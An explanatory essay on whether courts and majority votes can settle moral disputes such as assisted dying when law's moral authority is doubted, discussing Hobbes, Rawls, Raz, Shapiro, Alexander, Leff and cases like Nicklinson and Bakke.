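# Can law settle moral disputes when its own authority is in doubt?

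## What does it mean to settle a moral question by procedure?

Procedural settlement ends a dispute with a decision that binds because of how it was made, whatever its content. Court judgments and majority votes are the familiar forms. People use them to settle quarrels over debts and boundaries, but also moral questions such as abortion, capital punishment or assisted dying, where many of the losers still think the decision was wrong. Philosophers, lawyers and political scientists disagree about why such decisions bind, and whether they still bind once people doubt that law has any moral claim on them.

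The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave an early statement of the problem in *Leviathan* (1651), published as the English Civil War was ending. Chapter 5 compares reasoning to bookkeeping. Even experts get their sums wrong, and an account does not become correct because many people have approved it. So when two people dispute an account, neither can settle it by claiming that reason is on his side. Unless they agree to accept the decision of an arbitrator or judge, they will come to blows or leave the question open. Hobbes extends this to "all debates of what kind soever". He criticizes disputants who demand that right reason be the judge, because he thinks they mean their own reason. He compares them to a card player who insists, after the trump has been turned, that trumps are whichever suit he holds most of.

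The arbitrator's total in the bookkeeping example could be wrong, but the parties accept it because they need some total and have no better way to get one. In chapter 6, Hobbes goes further. He holds that each person calls good whatever he desires and evil whatever he hates, and that the things themselves supply no common rule. People who disagree may set up an arbitrator by consent and "make his sentence the rule thereof". Whether an arbitrator can get a moral question wrong therefore depends on whether the question has a right answer, as an account does, or has no common answer until he rules, as in chapter 6.

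### How a court and a vote produce a decision

When a country is divided over whether doctors may help terminally ill patients to die, a court can consider the question only after somebody brings a case, such as a patient seeking permission or a prosecutor charging a doctor. The judges then decide a narrower question than the one the public is arguing about, namely whether a statute forbids the act and whether the constitution allows such a statute. They hear evidence, apply the rules and issue an order, and the losing party may appeal until no higher court remains. The German sociologist Max Weber described the general pattern in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*. Each office has a defined sphere of competence, higher offices supervise lower ones and hear appeals from them, and officials may use compulsion only under definite conditions. After the last appeal, the doctor knows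 whether she faces prison, even though the public may still be arguing about assisted dying.

To settle a question by vote, somebody drafts a proposal that people can answer with yes or no. Rules fixed in advance determine who may vote and how large a majority is enough. Unlike judges, who normally have to give reasons for their decisions, voters don't have to explain their choice. Officials count the votes, and the result binds those who voted against it as much as those who voted for it.

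The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out Jean-Jacques Rousseau's explanation of why the outvoted should comply. He argued that a properly conducted vote reveals the common good, so those who lose discover that they had misjudged it. They correct their view and, in obeying, still follow their own will. This argument works only for voters who treat the result as good evidence about the common good. A voter who thinks the majority has licensed killing needs some other reason to comply.

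Courts and legislatures claim to give people a content-independent reason, a reason to do what a decision requires because it was decided and not because it is right. Weber's definition of obedience includes the same idea, that the person obeying acts on the command for its own sake, whatever he thinks of its merits.

### Three kinds of procedural justice

In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls (1999) classified procedures by whether there is a standard for the right result that does not depend on the procedure and, if there is, whether following the procedure guarantees that result.

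Rawls illustrates perfect procedural justice with the division of a cake among several people, assuming that equal shares are fair. One person cuts the cake and takes the last piece. He wants as much cake as he can get, so he tries to cut equal pieces. If he can cut accurately, the procedure produces the division that everyone knew beforehand would be fair. Rawls thinks such cases are rare, if not impossible, where much of practical interest is at stake.

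A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. It too has an independent standard, since the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. But nobody can design rules of evidence that always produce the correct verdict. A court can follow the law exactly and still convict an innocent person, and Rawls points out that such a miscarriage need not be anyone's fault.

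A fair gamble is an example of pure procedural justice. Several people voluntarily make a series of bets, with no cheating and at odds that favour nobody. However the money ends up, the distribution is fair, or at least not unfair, because no independent standard picks out a right distribution that the bets could fail to produce. This is the strict sense of "purely procedural". In everyday speech, people use the phrase for almost any decision made by the rules, which would include the trial.

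Rawls attaches two conditions. First, the players must actually carry out the procedure. Almost any distribution of money *could* have come about through fair bets, so if the possibility were enough, a thief could defend his takings by saying he might have won them. Second, the surrounding circumstances must be fair, or the procedure does not make its result fair.

Rawls classes even a just constitution as imperfect procedural justice. Legislators can follow it faithfully and still pass an unjust law, because the principles of justice supply a standard apart from the vote. Anyone who believes there is a truth about assisted dying will probably see a referendum on it in the same way, as something like a trial that may convict the innocent, while someone who believes there is no such truth may see it as closer to the gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on legitimacy attributes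 a position in between to "pure proceduralists" about democracy, who argue that citizens have no *shared* standard for judging results, so a fair way of resolving the disagreement is the only available source of legitimacy. Citizens can lack a shared standard even if some standard exists, so a vote may fit this description without being much like a gamble.

### Validity, legitimacy and authority

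People may mean several different things when they say a decision "has authority", and an argument can go wrong by switching between these meanings.

A rule is legally valid if it belongs to a legal system under that system's own tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* illustrates this with the theory of the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, under which a corporation's by-law is valid because the legislature, acting as the constitution provides, gave the corporation power to make it. The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart traced such tests to custom among officials, who share rules about who may decide disputes, which sources count as law and how law may change. Checking whether a rule is valid does not require judging its merit. A historian can know that Athenian law included ostracism without knowing whether ostracism was ever justified.

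Perceived legitimacy is a population's belief that an institution is entitled to decide, and surveys can measure it. In *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Engel (2026) argues that in political practice it is largely a matter of trust, because a voter has no real way to check how much she influenced any particular decision. He adds that trust is easy to destroy and hard to build.

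An institution has justified authority when it is morally entitled to decide, whether or not anybody believes it is. Some states are merely effective, or *de facto*, authorities. They claim a right to rule and enough people acquiesce, but they have no such right. Conversely, citizens may distrust a court that deserves their compliance. Surveys may therefore show that most people trust their highest court, but they can't establish whether people ought to trust it.

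Legal theorists disagree about how a law's validity relates to morality. Legal positivism is the view that what the law is depends on social facts and not necessarily on its moral merit. John Austin, an early nineteenth-century English jurist, wrote, "The existence of law is one thing; its merit and demerit another." Natural law theory is the view that law's authority, or even its status as law, depends on moral standards nobody enacted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Law* gives roughly the milder version, that the authority of legal standards derives at least partly from their moral merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law* cites Saint Augustine's dictum that an unjust law is not law for the stronger version, which concerns status as law.

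Legal positivism concerns only how one identifies the law. It does not hold that people must obey whatever is validly enacted, or that morality is a matter of opinion, though positivists are often taken to believe these things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on positivism, no legal positivist argues that validity alone shows that a law deserves obedience. Hart thought there was some duty to obey, grounded in fairness and limited by it. His student Joseph Raz denied even a provisional general duty to obey, including in a just state. A positivist can also consistently believe in objective moral truths. So both camps face a further question about the *normative basis* of law, meaning whatever makes it true that people ought to obey the law, beyond fear of sanctions.

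Weber distinguished three pure types of legitimate authority by the claims that rulers make and subjects accept. Traditional authority rests on the sanctity of long-standing custom, and charismatic authority on devotion to an exceptional person. Legal authority rests on belief in the legality of enacted rules and in the right of those who hold office under them to issue commands. Under legal authority, people obey an impersonal order, and they obey an official only within the scope of the office. A tax inspector, for example, can demand a tax return but not a personal favour.

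This type fits modern courts and legislatures best, and it places very few requirements on a law's content. Lawmakers may enact a rule on principle or merely for expediency, and may impose it without agreement. Waldron's *Desanctification of Law and the Problem of Absolutes* (2022) quotes Weber's description of modern law as a technical apparatus "devoid of all sacredness of content", which officials can keep changing as they find convenient. Weber was reporting a belief that sustains such systems, without trying to show that it is true. He recognised that many people submit for other reasons, such as self-interest, opportunism or helplessness.

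### Three doubts about law's basis

The claim that law has no moral authority can express at least three different doubts, and a reply to one may not help with the others.

One form of doubt is the view that there are no moral truths. Hobbes leans toward this view in his remarks about good and evil in chapter 6 of Leviathan. A person with this doubt thinks that neither side is right about assisted dying, and may well think that the claim that citizens ought to respect the courts isn't true either.

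Another doubt is that citizens share no moral foundation, which can be true even when every side is completely confident in its moral views. Rawls discusses a believer who holds that everyone must obey God and accept the truth. Without disputing this principle, he replies that even if everyone agreed that God's will should be followed, they would still have no rule for deciding between rival interpretations of it, and their agreement would not give any person or institution the authority to impose one. Hobbes's quarrelling accountants are in much the same position, since each is sure that a correct total exists and that he has it.

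The remaining doubt is whether a particular legal order has forfeited its claim to authority through its own actions. In John Locke's classic account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on legitimacy explains, a government that loses its people's consent or oversteps natural law is no longer legitimate, and people are no longer obliged to obey it. Some constitutions provide for this possibility. Engel cites Article 20(4) of Germany's Basic Law, which grants citizens a right of resistance.

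A person who says that a regime has forfeited its claim to authority is usually appealing to moral standards that the regime has broken. That appeal is hard to reconcile with the view that there are no moral truths, although the same speaker sometimes uses both in political argument. Doubts about moral truth and about shared foundations are easier to combine, and Waldron suggests that historically the two have tended to accompany a change in law itself. He argues that confidence in moral absolutes weakened as law lost its sacred or absolute character.

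### Three grades of stability

To ask whether a settlement "lasts" is also ambiguous, because people can comply with a decision in ways that look identical from outside.

The lowest grade is obedience under threat, where the losers comply because the police would make them. Weber noted that rulers with a loyal armed staff and helpless subjects can drop even the pretence of legitimacy. But they still have to keep the staff loyal, and he thought a bond based on material interest alone was relatively unstable.

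Willing acceptance is a higher grade of settlement. The losers still think the decision is wrong, but they comply without being forced because they believe the court or the electorate is entitled to make it. Weber thought that belief in an order's legitimacy produces more regular conduct than self-interest or habit does.

The most demanding grade of settlement is compliance that survives a shift in power. It requires that the losing side still comply after it wins the next election or gains control of the army, when it could defy the old decision with few consequences. That side may still change the decision by the agreed procedure, for example by repealing a statute in a lawful vote. Rawls mentions political parties whose doctrines commit them to suppress constitutional liberties whenever they have the power. While such a party is weak, it may obey every ruling, and an observer would struggle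 to tell its members from loyal citizens who happen to have lost. A peace that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile is called a *modus vivendi*.

Rawls was fairly hopeful that acceptance can move up these grades over time. People whose liberties a just constitution protects tend, other things equal, to grow attached to it, so an intolerant group may gradually lose its intolerance. He made an exception for groups that are strong from the start or that grow too fast for the attachment to form, and said that philosophy alone could not resolve what to do about them. A survey can detect willing acceptance, but some of the people who report it may be accepting defeat only because they expect to win next time. It is hard to know whether they would keep complying after a shift in power until one happens. Stability in the full sense means the last grade, in which the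 losing side goes on complying even after it gains the power to defy the decision.

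## How can a ruling settle a question on which people still disagree?

A vote or court ruling on assisted dying does not refute the arguments of the people who lose. If it changes what they ought to do, it must do so in some way other than by proving them wrong. Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of how this could happen.

### Raz's arbitrator

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz considers two people who refer a dispute to an arbitrator and agree to abide by the decision. Suppose they are a homeowner and a builder who disagree about who should pay for a cracked wall. The arbitrator ought to decide on the basis of the reasons that bear on the dispute, such as the wording of the contract, the quality of the work and the state of the ground. She rules that the builder must pay two thirds of the cost. Her ruling then takes the place of those reasons. If the builder pays less because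 the ground was poor, he counts the ground twice, since the arbitrator has already allowed for it. He also makes a judgment that he agreed to leave to her.

Raz built a general theory of authority on this pattern. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, sets out its main claims:

- Authorities should base their directives on reasons that already apply to the people they direct (the dependence thesis).
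- A directive replaces some of those reasons, so people should not simply add it to the others and weigh them all together (the preemption thesis).
- The normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second will do better, by the reasons that apply to her, if she treats the first person's directives as binding than if she tries to work out what to do herself (the normal justification thesis).

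Hershovitz illustrates the last claim with two patients. Andy knows nothing about medicine, so he is more likely to take the right drug if he follows his doctor's orders. Dave is a doctor whose mother likes to prescribe folk remedies, and she has no such authority over him. But Dave may still do better by deferring to a colleague who knows slightly less than he does, because his own illness may cloud his judgment. So a person may have authority over some people and on some subjects but not others. An official without special knowledge of roads can also have authority if she can get everyone to drive on the same side, because this helps drivers do what they already have reason to do.

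A ruling would not settle much if it only gave people a content-independent reason. A mother gives her child such a reason when she tells him to go to the store with his brother, since she could also have given him a reason to stay by telling him to stay. A neighbour who asks for help with her groceries creates a new reason too, but she expects people to weigh her request against whatever else they have to do. If a court's ruling worked like a request, an opponent of assisted dying would weigh it against her belief that the practice is killing, and the belief would usually outweigh the ruling. Raz therefore needs the stronger claim that a ruling replaces reasons.

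The loser can go on thinking about the excluded reasons, as long as she does not act on them in the matter the authority has decided. So she can accept a ruling as binding while believing it wrong, and it seems she can also campaign for its repeal. Raz saw the same structure in the doctrine of *res judicata*, under which a party cannot sue again on a claim that a court has finally decided.

Raz also thought that a clearly mistaken directive might not bind, and he distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. If a long column of whole numbers includes a single fraction, a whole-number total must be wrong. The mistake may be tiny, but anyone can see it at a glance. Another total may be off by thousands, and nobody could tell without adding up the column again. Raz's exception covers only the first kind of mistake, because checking for the second would mean redoing the work that the authority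 was there to do. The example resembles Hobbes's disputed account, except that here the parties can reject some totals without going back to their own arithmetic.

### Why a plan must not reopen the question

Raz concluded that people must be able to find out what an authority has decided without "raising the very same issues which the authority is there to settle". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003), the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro generalized this argument. He later made it part of a theory of law in *Legality* (2011). According to *Legality, Morality, Duality* (Davis 2014), Shapiro thinks that laws are plans, or norms very like plans, and that communities need them when they face many serious moral problems whose solutions are complex, contentious or arbitrary. Farmers and ranchers, for instance, have to decide whether to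 hold land in common or privately, how to allocate it, and what owners may do with it. Improvisation and private agreements are unlikely to be enough.

A plan is useful because it saves people from deliberating again. Suppose that a legislature, after years of argument, enacts a statute saying that doctors may help patients to die whenever this is morally right. The statute may be valid, but it settles nothing, because a doctor who reads it still has to answer the question that divided the country. If the statute instead required two doctors to certify that the patient had less than six months to live, even people who thought it monstrous could tell what it permitted.

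They also have to be willing to act on it without another debate. If every official must first satisfy himself that the six-month limit was the right choice, the vote hasn't settled the question. Davis adds that the plan may be meant to restrain individual moral judgment, so a judge who relies heavily on her own can make outcomes less predictable. Shapiro calls a legal system's way of distributing responsibility for moral judgment its "economy of trust", and some systems are designed with very little trust in judges.

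One objection is that real law is full of moral language, such as constitutional bans on cruel punishments and promises of equal treatment. Davis argues that in a complex system like the American one, an interpreter who is morally bound to follow the law often has to make moral judgments to reach a definite view of what the law is. If so, the constitutional text doesn't settle whether a particular punishment is cruel, and at most indicates who will. But once the highest court rules, prison officials still need to know what the ruling requires without repeating the judges' moral argument. So Shapiro's point about settlement seems to hold despite the objection, whether or not his wider defence of legal positivism does.

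### The gap between rule and reason

A person can understand a clear ruling and still be confident that it gives the wrong answer in the case in front of her. The American legal theorist Larry Alexander thinks this is the central problem of law. *The Gap* (Alexander, 1991) describes a gap that can always arise between what people have reason to do, all things considered, and what they have reason to have their rules require. Lawmakers use blunt rules because people make mistakes when they apply moral principles directly. But blunt rules give the wrong answer in some cases, and a person who correctly identifies such a case has good reason to break the rule.

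Alexander and Sherwin (1994), in *The Deceptive Nature of Rules*, give the example of a rule requiring drivers to stop at intersections. An authority could instead tell people to drive safely. But drivers lack data about traffic, overrate the importance of their own errands, and may be unwilling to hold back unless others do too. The authority may therefore get better results from the stopping rule, even though some drivers will stop at empty intersections for no benefit.

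Suppose a rule gives the right answer in 90 of 100 cases. People who use their own judgment spot 8 of its 10 errors, but they also wrongly reject the rule in 20 of the 90 cases it gets right.

| | Always follow the rule | Follow it only when convinced |
|---|---|---|
| 90 cases where the rule is right | 90 right | 70 right, 20 wrong |
| 10 cases where the rule is wrong | 10 wrong | 8 right, 2 wrong |
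| Total right | 90 | 78 |

People do worse here by following their own judgment than by obeying the rule, even though they catch most of the rule's errors. Breaking the rule gains them 8 right answers and loses them 20. If all mistakes are equally bad, obedience is better whenever people wrongly reject the rule more often than they rightly reject it. An official who can't tell in advance which objectors will be right therefore has a good argument for demanding obedience in all 100 cases.

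People reject the rule in 28 cases and are right in 8 of them, about 29%. So someone who feels convinced that the rule is wrong this time should probably still obey it if she knows nothing else about how reliable her judgment is.

But the 28 cases probably range from vague hunches to obvious errors, and she may have specific evidence that hers is an obvious error. If she is right, obeying gives the wrong answer today and does nothing to correct the 20 cases in which somebody else, or she herself on another day, wrongly rejects the rule. The 90% figure is a good reason to want people to be disposed to obey, but it does not show that obeying is correct in this case. However, many of the people in those 20 cases also think they have specific evidence.

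The table also gives every mistake the same weight. If wrongly following the rule does three times as much harm as wrongly breaking it, constant obedience causes 30 units of harm (10 errors at 3 units each), while own judgment causes 26 (2 errors at 3 units each, plus 20 at 1 unit each). With these error rates, own judgment does less harm once the ratio exceeds 2.5. Somebody who thinks a mistaken ruling permits killing will put the ratio much higher, so she may reject even the policy of constant obedience.

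### Attempts to close the gap

Alexander argues against solving this by writing the exception into the rule, because a rule that people must follow unless the reasons for doing so are outweighed would have almost no value as a rule. Everyone would be back to judging each case on its merits, which in the example means 78 right answers.

Frederick Schauer, another legal theorist, proposed a presumption instead, under which people may break a rule only if the reasons against following it are stronger by some fixed margin. Raz's exception for clear mistakes is similar. Suppose people depart from the rule only when the error looks obvious, and that this happens in 4 of the 10 bad cases and 1 of the good ones. They then get 93 answers right, which is more than they would by always obeying. But they also notice 4 other errors and have to follow the rule anyway. As Alexander says of Schauer's proposal,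 people must still obey whenever the reasons for breaking a rule are stronger by less than the margin.

Punishment gives people a further reason to comply, but officials must be willing to impose it. Alexander accepts that it may be morally good to punish people "for breaking morally good rules for morally good reasons". But he thinks this is psychologically unstable, because it is hard to punish somebody who everyone admits did the right thing.

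Another possibility is that people never notice the gap between following a rule and doing what is right. Alexander and Sherwin argue that rules work best when people believe that following them is right in every case they cover. Because this belief is false, they say that rule-makers "lie", in a loose sense of the word. This may work for stop signs, which few drivers think about much, but it is much less likely to work for a ruling on abortion or assisted dying, where the losers have often thought about the question at length.

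Shapiro draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning, which holds that it can be rational to act on an earlier intention without reconsidering it, if the habit of doing so serves a person well over time. Sherwin (2016), in *The Importance of 'The Gap'*, replies that this only works while the person does not reflect. On Bratman's own theory, once she has reconsidered and concluded that she ought not to follow the rule, following it is no longer rational. So a defender of planning has to say that she may ignore evidence that the rule is wrong this time. Sherwin compares this to the nineteenth-century philosopher W. K. Clifford's example of a shipowner who stifled his doubts about his ship and sent its passengers to their deaths. Her reply is not decisive, because philosophers disagree about whether people have a duty to form beliefs from the evidence they hold. But a doctor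 who is asked to help a patient die can hardly avoid forming a belief about whether she should.

Raz would presumably answer that the ruling binds her even when it is mistaken, unless the mistake is clear, because an authority whose directives bound only when they were correct would bring none of its benefits. But as Sherwin notes in a later essay, *Exclusionary Rules* (2018), the gap casts doubt on whether any reasons exclude other reasons. Philosophers also disagree about whether law itself gives people moral reasons to act. Flanigan, in *Do We Have Reasons to Obey the Law?*, argues that people have content-independent reasons to obey the law because it is the law, and that these sometimes amount to an obligation. Alexander denies that laws give people moral reasons of their own to act. He adds that even if they did, the gap would narrow but not close unless those reasons were always strong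 enough to outweigh the opposing ones.

### Who counts the right answers?

The 100-case example assumes that somebody knows which answers were right. That is often reasonable in medicine, since Andy and his doctor both want him to recover and can eventually see whether he does. People who disagree about assisted dying have no shared measure of success. A supporter may count a peaceful death at the patient's request as a success for the rule, while an opponent will count the same death as an error, so both could fill in the table honestly and get different results.

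This doesn't refute Raz, because his test concerns the reasons that actually apply to people, which may differ from the reasons they believe they have. A court could therefore have justified authority over a moral question even if half the country disputed it. But the loser can't easily use the test to find out whether the court has that authority. To check directly whether the court's answers are better than hers, she would have to compare them with the correct ones, which are what the parties disagree about.

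She could look for indirect evidence instead. Judges may be less biased than the parties, have more time, and hear both sides. If she stands to inherit from a patient who wants to die, she has good reason to distrust her own view, as Dave did with his illness. This kind of evidence is much weaker when the dispute is over a basic premise, such as whether it is wrong to kill a person who asks to die, because two careful and impartial people can still disagree about that. Hershovitz observes that experts are harder to identify in morality than in medicine or music, and that some people deny there are any. He argues that Raz's test is inadequate for democratic governments, partly because citizens care about how a decision was made as well as whether it was good. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, reaches a similar conclusion.

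Raz's test works better where the parties share some reasons. Both sides may want hospitals to follow the same rules and doctors to know whether they are risking prison. If the law already permits assisted dying, people with very different views may each do better with a fixed waiting period than with none, even if one side would have preferred 14 days and the other 21. But this reasoning only applies to people who care more about having a common rule than about which rule it is. Someone who regards the whole practice as murder may prefer legal uncertainty because it frightens doctors away. For her, Raz's test may support the law's authority over hospital paperwork but leave open whether the law has authority to decide if assisted dying should be allowed.

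### Agreeing without agreeing why

Judges also disagree about moral foundations, yet they have to decide cases together. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained how they do this in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). People often agree on a result, or on a modest principle that explains it, while disagreeing about the deeper theory that would justify either. For example, they may all want to protect endangered species, some because they believe humans have duties to nature and others because they hope for new medicines. Sunstein thought judges should usually rely on such agreements, because they have limited time and must work with colleagues whose convictions differ from theirs. This is also easier on the losing side, because the court doesn't tell them that their deepest beliefs are false.

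In 2000, surgeons in England wanted to separate conjoined twins, known in court as Jodie and Mary. Mary depended on Jodie's heart and would die in the operation, but without the operation both girls would probably die within months. Their parents, who were Catholic, refused consent. All three Court of Appeal judges allowed the operation, but for different reasons. Lord Justice Brooke relied mainly on the doctrine of necessity, which can excuse an otherwise criminal act that avoids a greater evil. Lord Justice Ward compared the operation to defending Jodie against a threat to her life, while Lord Justice Robert Walker stressed that the surgeons' purpose would not be to kill Mary. The judges didn't have to agree on when killing is permissible, because each judge's reasoning allowed this operation.

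Agreement of this kind gives less guidance about the next case. Ward warned against reading the decision as permission for doctors to kill any patient who could not survive. In 2012 Tony Nicklinson, whom a stroke had left almost completely paralysed, asked the High Court to declare that necessity would protect a doctor who ended his life at his request. A judge who put personal autonomy first had reason to grant the request, while one who put the sanctity of life first had reason to refuse it. Judges could not avoid that choice by reasoning narrowly from earlier cases. The underlying theories also matter when a judge suspects that a consensus is wrong, since asking what justifies a shared result may be the only way to criticize it.

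The High Court refused Nicklinson's request, and the Court of Appeal rejected the necessity argument again in 2013. Judges in both courts said that such a change to the law was a matter for Parliament. People with opposed views of assisted dying could agree on this modest principle, since it concerned who should decide rather than what the answer should be. A judge who privately thought the existing law was right could apply it without conflict, but one who thought it was cruel needed a reason to apply it anyway, and Nicklinson's family needed a reason to accept it.

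## Why might law need a normative basis to do this?

Tony Nicklinson's widow took his case to the UK Supreme Court, which dismissed it in 2014. She could accept that the judges had the legal power to decide and still ask why she ought to go along with a law she opposed. Several writers have argued that no procedure can answer that question on its own, so law needs a normative basis from somewhere else. None of them puts the argument in exactly this form, but it comes to five premises:

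1. A ruling settles a moral dispute only if the losers have a reason to comply with a decision they think is wrong.
2. That reason must come from the standing of the procedure, since the losers reject what it decided.
3. That somebody followed a procedure is a fact, and a fact alone yields no "ought".
4. So a further norm must give the procedure its standing, and the procedure cannot create that norm without circularity.
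5. If the norm is in doubt, only fear, habit and advantage remain as motives for complying, and these shift with power.

If all five are true, a legal order whose basis people doubt cannot settle moral disputes in a way that outlasts a change in who holds power.

Premise 3 goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who complained that writers on morality move from what *is* the case to what *ought* to be without explaining the step. Suppose a parliament legalises assisted dying by 320 votes to 280. It doesn't follow from the vote alone that an opponent ought to comply, any more than 280 coffee drinkers ought to switch to tea because 320 people prefer it. The conclusion follows only if we add the premise that citizens ought to comply with what parliament enacts.

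Premise 4 concerns where this addition could come from. Parliament could pass an Obedience Act declaring that everyone ought to obey Acts of Parliament, but a person who doubts that she must obey such Acts will also doubt that she must obey this one. A lawyer could point instead to the constitution that gives parliament its powers. But some assembly adopted the constitution by a vote, and the doubter can ask why that vote binds her.

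### Leff's question

Arthur Leff, a law professor at Yale, gave the best-known defence of premises 3 and 4 in a lecture published in 1979 as "Unspeakable Ethics, Unnatural Law". Connor (2008), in *Comments on Arthur Leff's "Unspeakable Ethics, Unnatural Law"*, reproduces the lecture for a class. Calhoun (2004), in *Grounding Normative Assertions*, still called Leff's criticism irrefutable, though incomplete.

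Leff starts from the claim that every moral statement is an evaluation and so needs an evaluator. When somebody says that adultery is wrong, a listener can always reply with what Leff calls "the grand sez who". To end the questioning, a legal system needs an evaluator whom nobody else is entitled to judge, and Leff considers several candidates.

Some statements make themselves true. When a registrar pronounces a couple married, they are married, but only because legal rules give her that power. A person would need a similar rule to make something wrong by declaring it wrong, and people dispute who may make such rules. Leff thinks that God, if He exists, makes something wrong by saying that it is, and that no person, process or document could do this. He takes no position on whether God exists.

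If each individual is the final authority on right and wrong, nobody can criticise anybody else's values. Leff imagines two such people who want the same object, and one shoulders the other aside and takes it. An observer can say who gave way, but the theory gives no basis for saying who ought to have done so. A treaty between them would not help, because on this view a promise binds only someone who thinks promises ought to be kept.

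If each person's view has equal authority, a majority shows only that more people hold one view than another. The rule that the majority wins must come from something other than the views being counted. Leff also refuses to give extra weight to people whose views are careful and consistent, because someone would first have to declare that such views are better.

Leff thinks the US Constitution can take God's place "as long as the Constitution is accepted, or at least not overthrown". He calls its choices arbitrary, but only in the way an American football rule is arbitrary when it lets a foul cancel a touchdown. The rule could have been different, and yet it still decides the game. However, the Constitution gives final authority both to majorities and to individuals, through their rights. Where the text doesn't settle which prevails, judges have to choose, and the losers can ask "sez who?"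 again.

Leff also rejects defining law as whatever people in fact obey. That definition would make every legal system equally valid, including a tyrant's, and would give an objector no reason to comply with any. He ends the lecture by insisting that napalming babies is bad and that evil exists, and then asks once more who says so.

Calhoun quotes Leff's remark elsewhere that mankind without God has "a Gödel problem", the problem of validating a system's premises from within it. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The comparison fits the Obedience Act but is less gloomy than Leff intended. Mathematicians went on trusting arithmetic after 1931, and an internal proof wouldn't have reassured a doubter anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency.

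The most questionable step in Leff's argument is his claim that evaluations need evaluators. Somebody who believes in moral truths can say that cruelty is wrong whether or not anyone has declared it so, just as seven is prime whether or not anyone says it is. On that view, "Sez who?" is the wrong question. The Underground Thomist, a blog on natural law, makes the related point that lawyers who share Leff's predicament have already accepted a picture of nature as chaotic and meaningless. A doubter can also challenge Leff's exemption for God by asking why she ought to do what God says. Leff's answer depends largely on how he defines God. Connor thinks everything in the lecture leads to God, although Leff never takes that step.

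But even if moral truths exist, they help a court only if one of them is about who should decide. Rawls made the same point about God's will.

### When the majority is unjust

In January 2004, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and Joseph Ratzinger, the German cardinal who became Pope Benedict XVI the following year, lectured in Munich on whether a free state needs moral foundations that come before politics. In a passage quoted by the National Catholic Reporter, Ratzinger reasons that people rarely all agree, so a democracy has to delegate decisions or make them by majority. But majorities "can be blind or unjust". He asks whether anyone can still call it justice, or even law, if a majority uses its laws to oppress a religious or racial minority. He concludes that the majority principle always leaves open the question of law's ethical foundations.

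Requiring a bigger majority does not solve the problem, because the majority in Ratzinger's example may already be overwhelming. Some constitutions prevent any later majority from removing certain rights, which protects the minority in practice. But an earlier assembly chose those rights, and it could have chosen badly. Anyone who defends its choice has to explain why those rights matter, which requires a moral argument rather than a procedural one.

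Ratzinger assumes the kind of moral truth that Leff could not find a basis for, because he can call a majority unjust only if it has violated some standard. But he does not want the state to take its laws from the Church. In the closing theses printed in *Exchange between Jürgen Habermas and Joseph Cardinal Ratzinger* (Habermas and Ratzinger, 2004), he warns of dangerous pathologies in religion, which reason has to control, and of pathologies in reason, for which he cites the atomic bomb. He hopes faith and reason will correct each other and thereby bring out values that all people somehow know or sense.

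This is most convincing for cases like racial persecution, where almost everyone outside the majority can see that it is acting unjustly. It helps less with assisted dying. A supporter may sense that nobody should have to die in agony against her will, and an opponent may sense that doctors must never kill. They may both be right about what they sense, but somebody still has to decide for the country.

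### A truce between rival moralities

The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thought this difficulty ran through the whole of modern politics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre*, he held that people can rationally determine the best life for human beings. But he complained that modern citizens no longer share the premises they would need to argue about it.

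In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre describes two citizens who disagree about taxes. One thinks he is entitled to keep what he has legitimately earned. The other thinks justice requires meeting people's basic needs, even if this means taking from those who have earned more. Each reasons correctly from his own starting point. MacIntyre argues that neither modern culture nor its philosophers have found a method for weighing a claim based on earning against a claim based on need. Robert Nozick and John Rawls worked out the two positions in detail, but each began from premises the other side rejects.

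The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had urged people to see the US Supreme Court as testing laws against a consistent set of moral principles. MacIntyre replied that American society as a whole has no shared first principles for the Court to invoke. He concluded that one of the Court's functions must be to keep the peace between groups with incompatible ideas of justice by treating them even-handedly.

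MacIntyre's example is *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978). A medical school had set aside 16 of its 100 places for minority applicants and turned down Allan Bakke, who was white. Four justices thought the scheme unlawful and four would have upheld it. The ninth, Lewis Powell, decided the case by joining one group to forbid the fixed quota and the other to let universities take race into account. No other justice held both views. MacIntyre, who wrote that modern politics "is civil war carried on by other means", thought the Court was negotiating a truce and that anyone who searched for a consistent principle behind the result had missed the point.

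He may have been too quick to dismiss Powell's reasons. Powell argued that a university may seek a diverse student body, and may do so by treating race as one factor among many, without a quota. That is a principle, even if no other justice fully shared it. Such a truce also needs some common ground, because even-handedness will only calm people who care about being treated even-handedly.

Later events partly fit MacIntyre's account. The compromise lasted 45 years, until 2023, when the Court's membership had changed and a majority ruled against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. As one would expect of a truce, the terms changed with the balance of votes on the Court. But opponents of the compromise had overturned it by bringing a lawsuit, and Harvard announced that it would comply with a ruling it had spent years trying to prevent. Neither side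 treated losing as a reason to defy the Court, though it's hard to say whether this was out of respect for the Court or a sensible fear of losing federal money.

### The state that cannot guarantee its own conditions

Premise 5 concerns what keeps people complying. On this subject, Germans usually quote the constitutional lawyer Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde: "The liberal, secularized state is sustained by conditions it cannot itself guarantee" (translation used by Tinnevelt, 2025, in *Militant Constitutionalism and the Paradoxes of Liberalism*). Hungarian Conservative's *'Theologians' on Modern Politics* traces the sentence to a 1964 lecture on how the modern state emerged through secularization.

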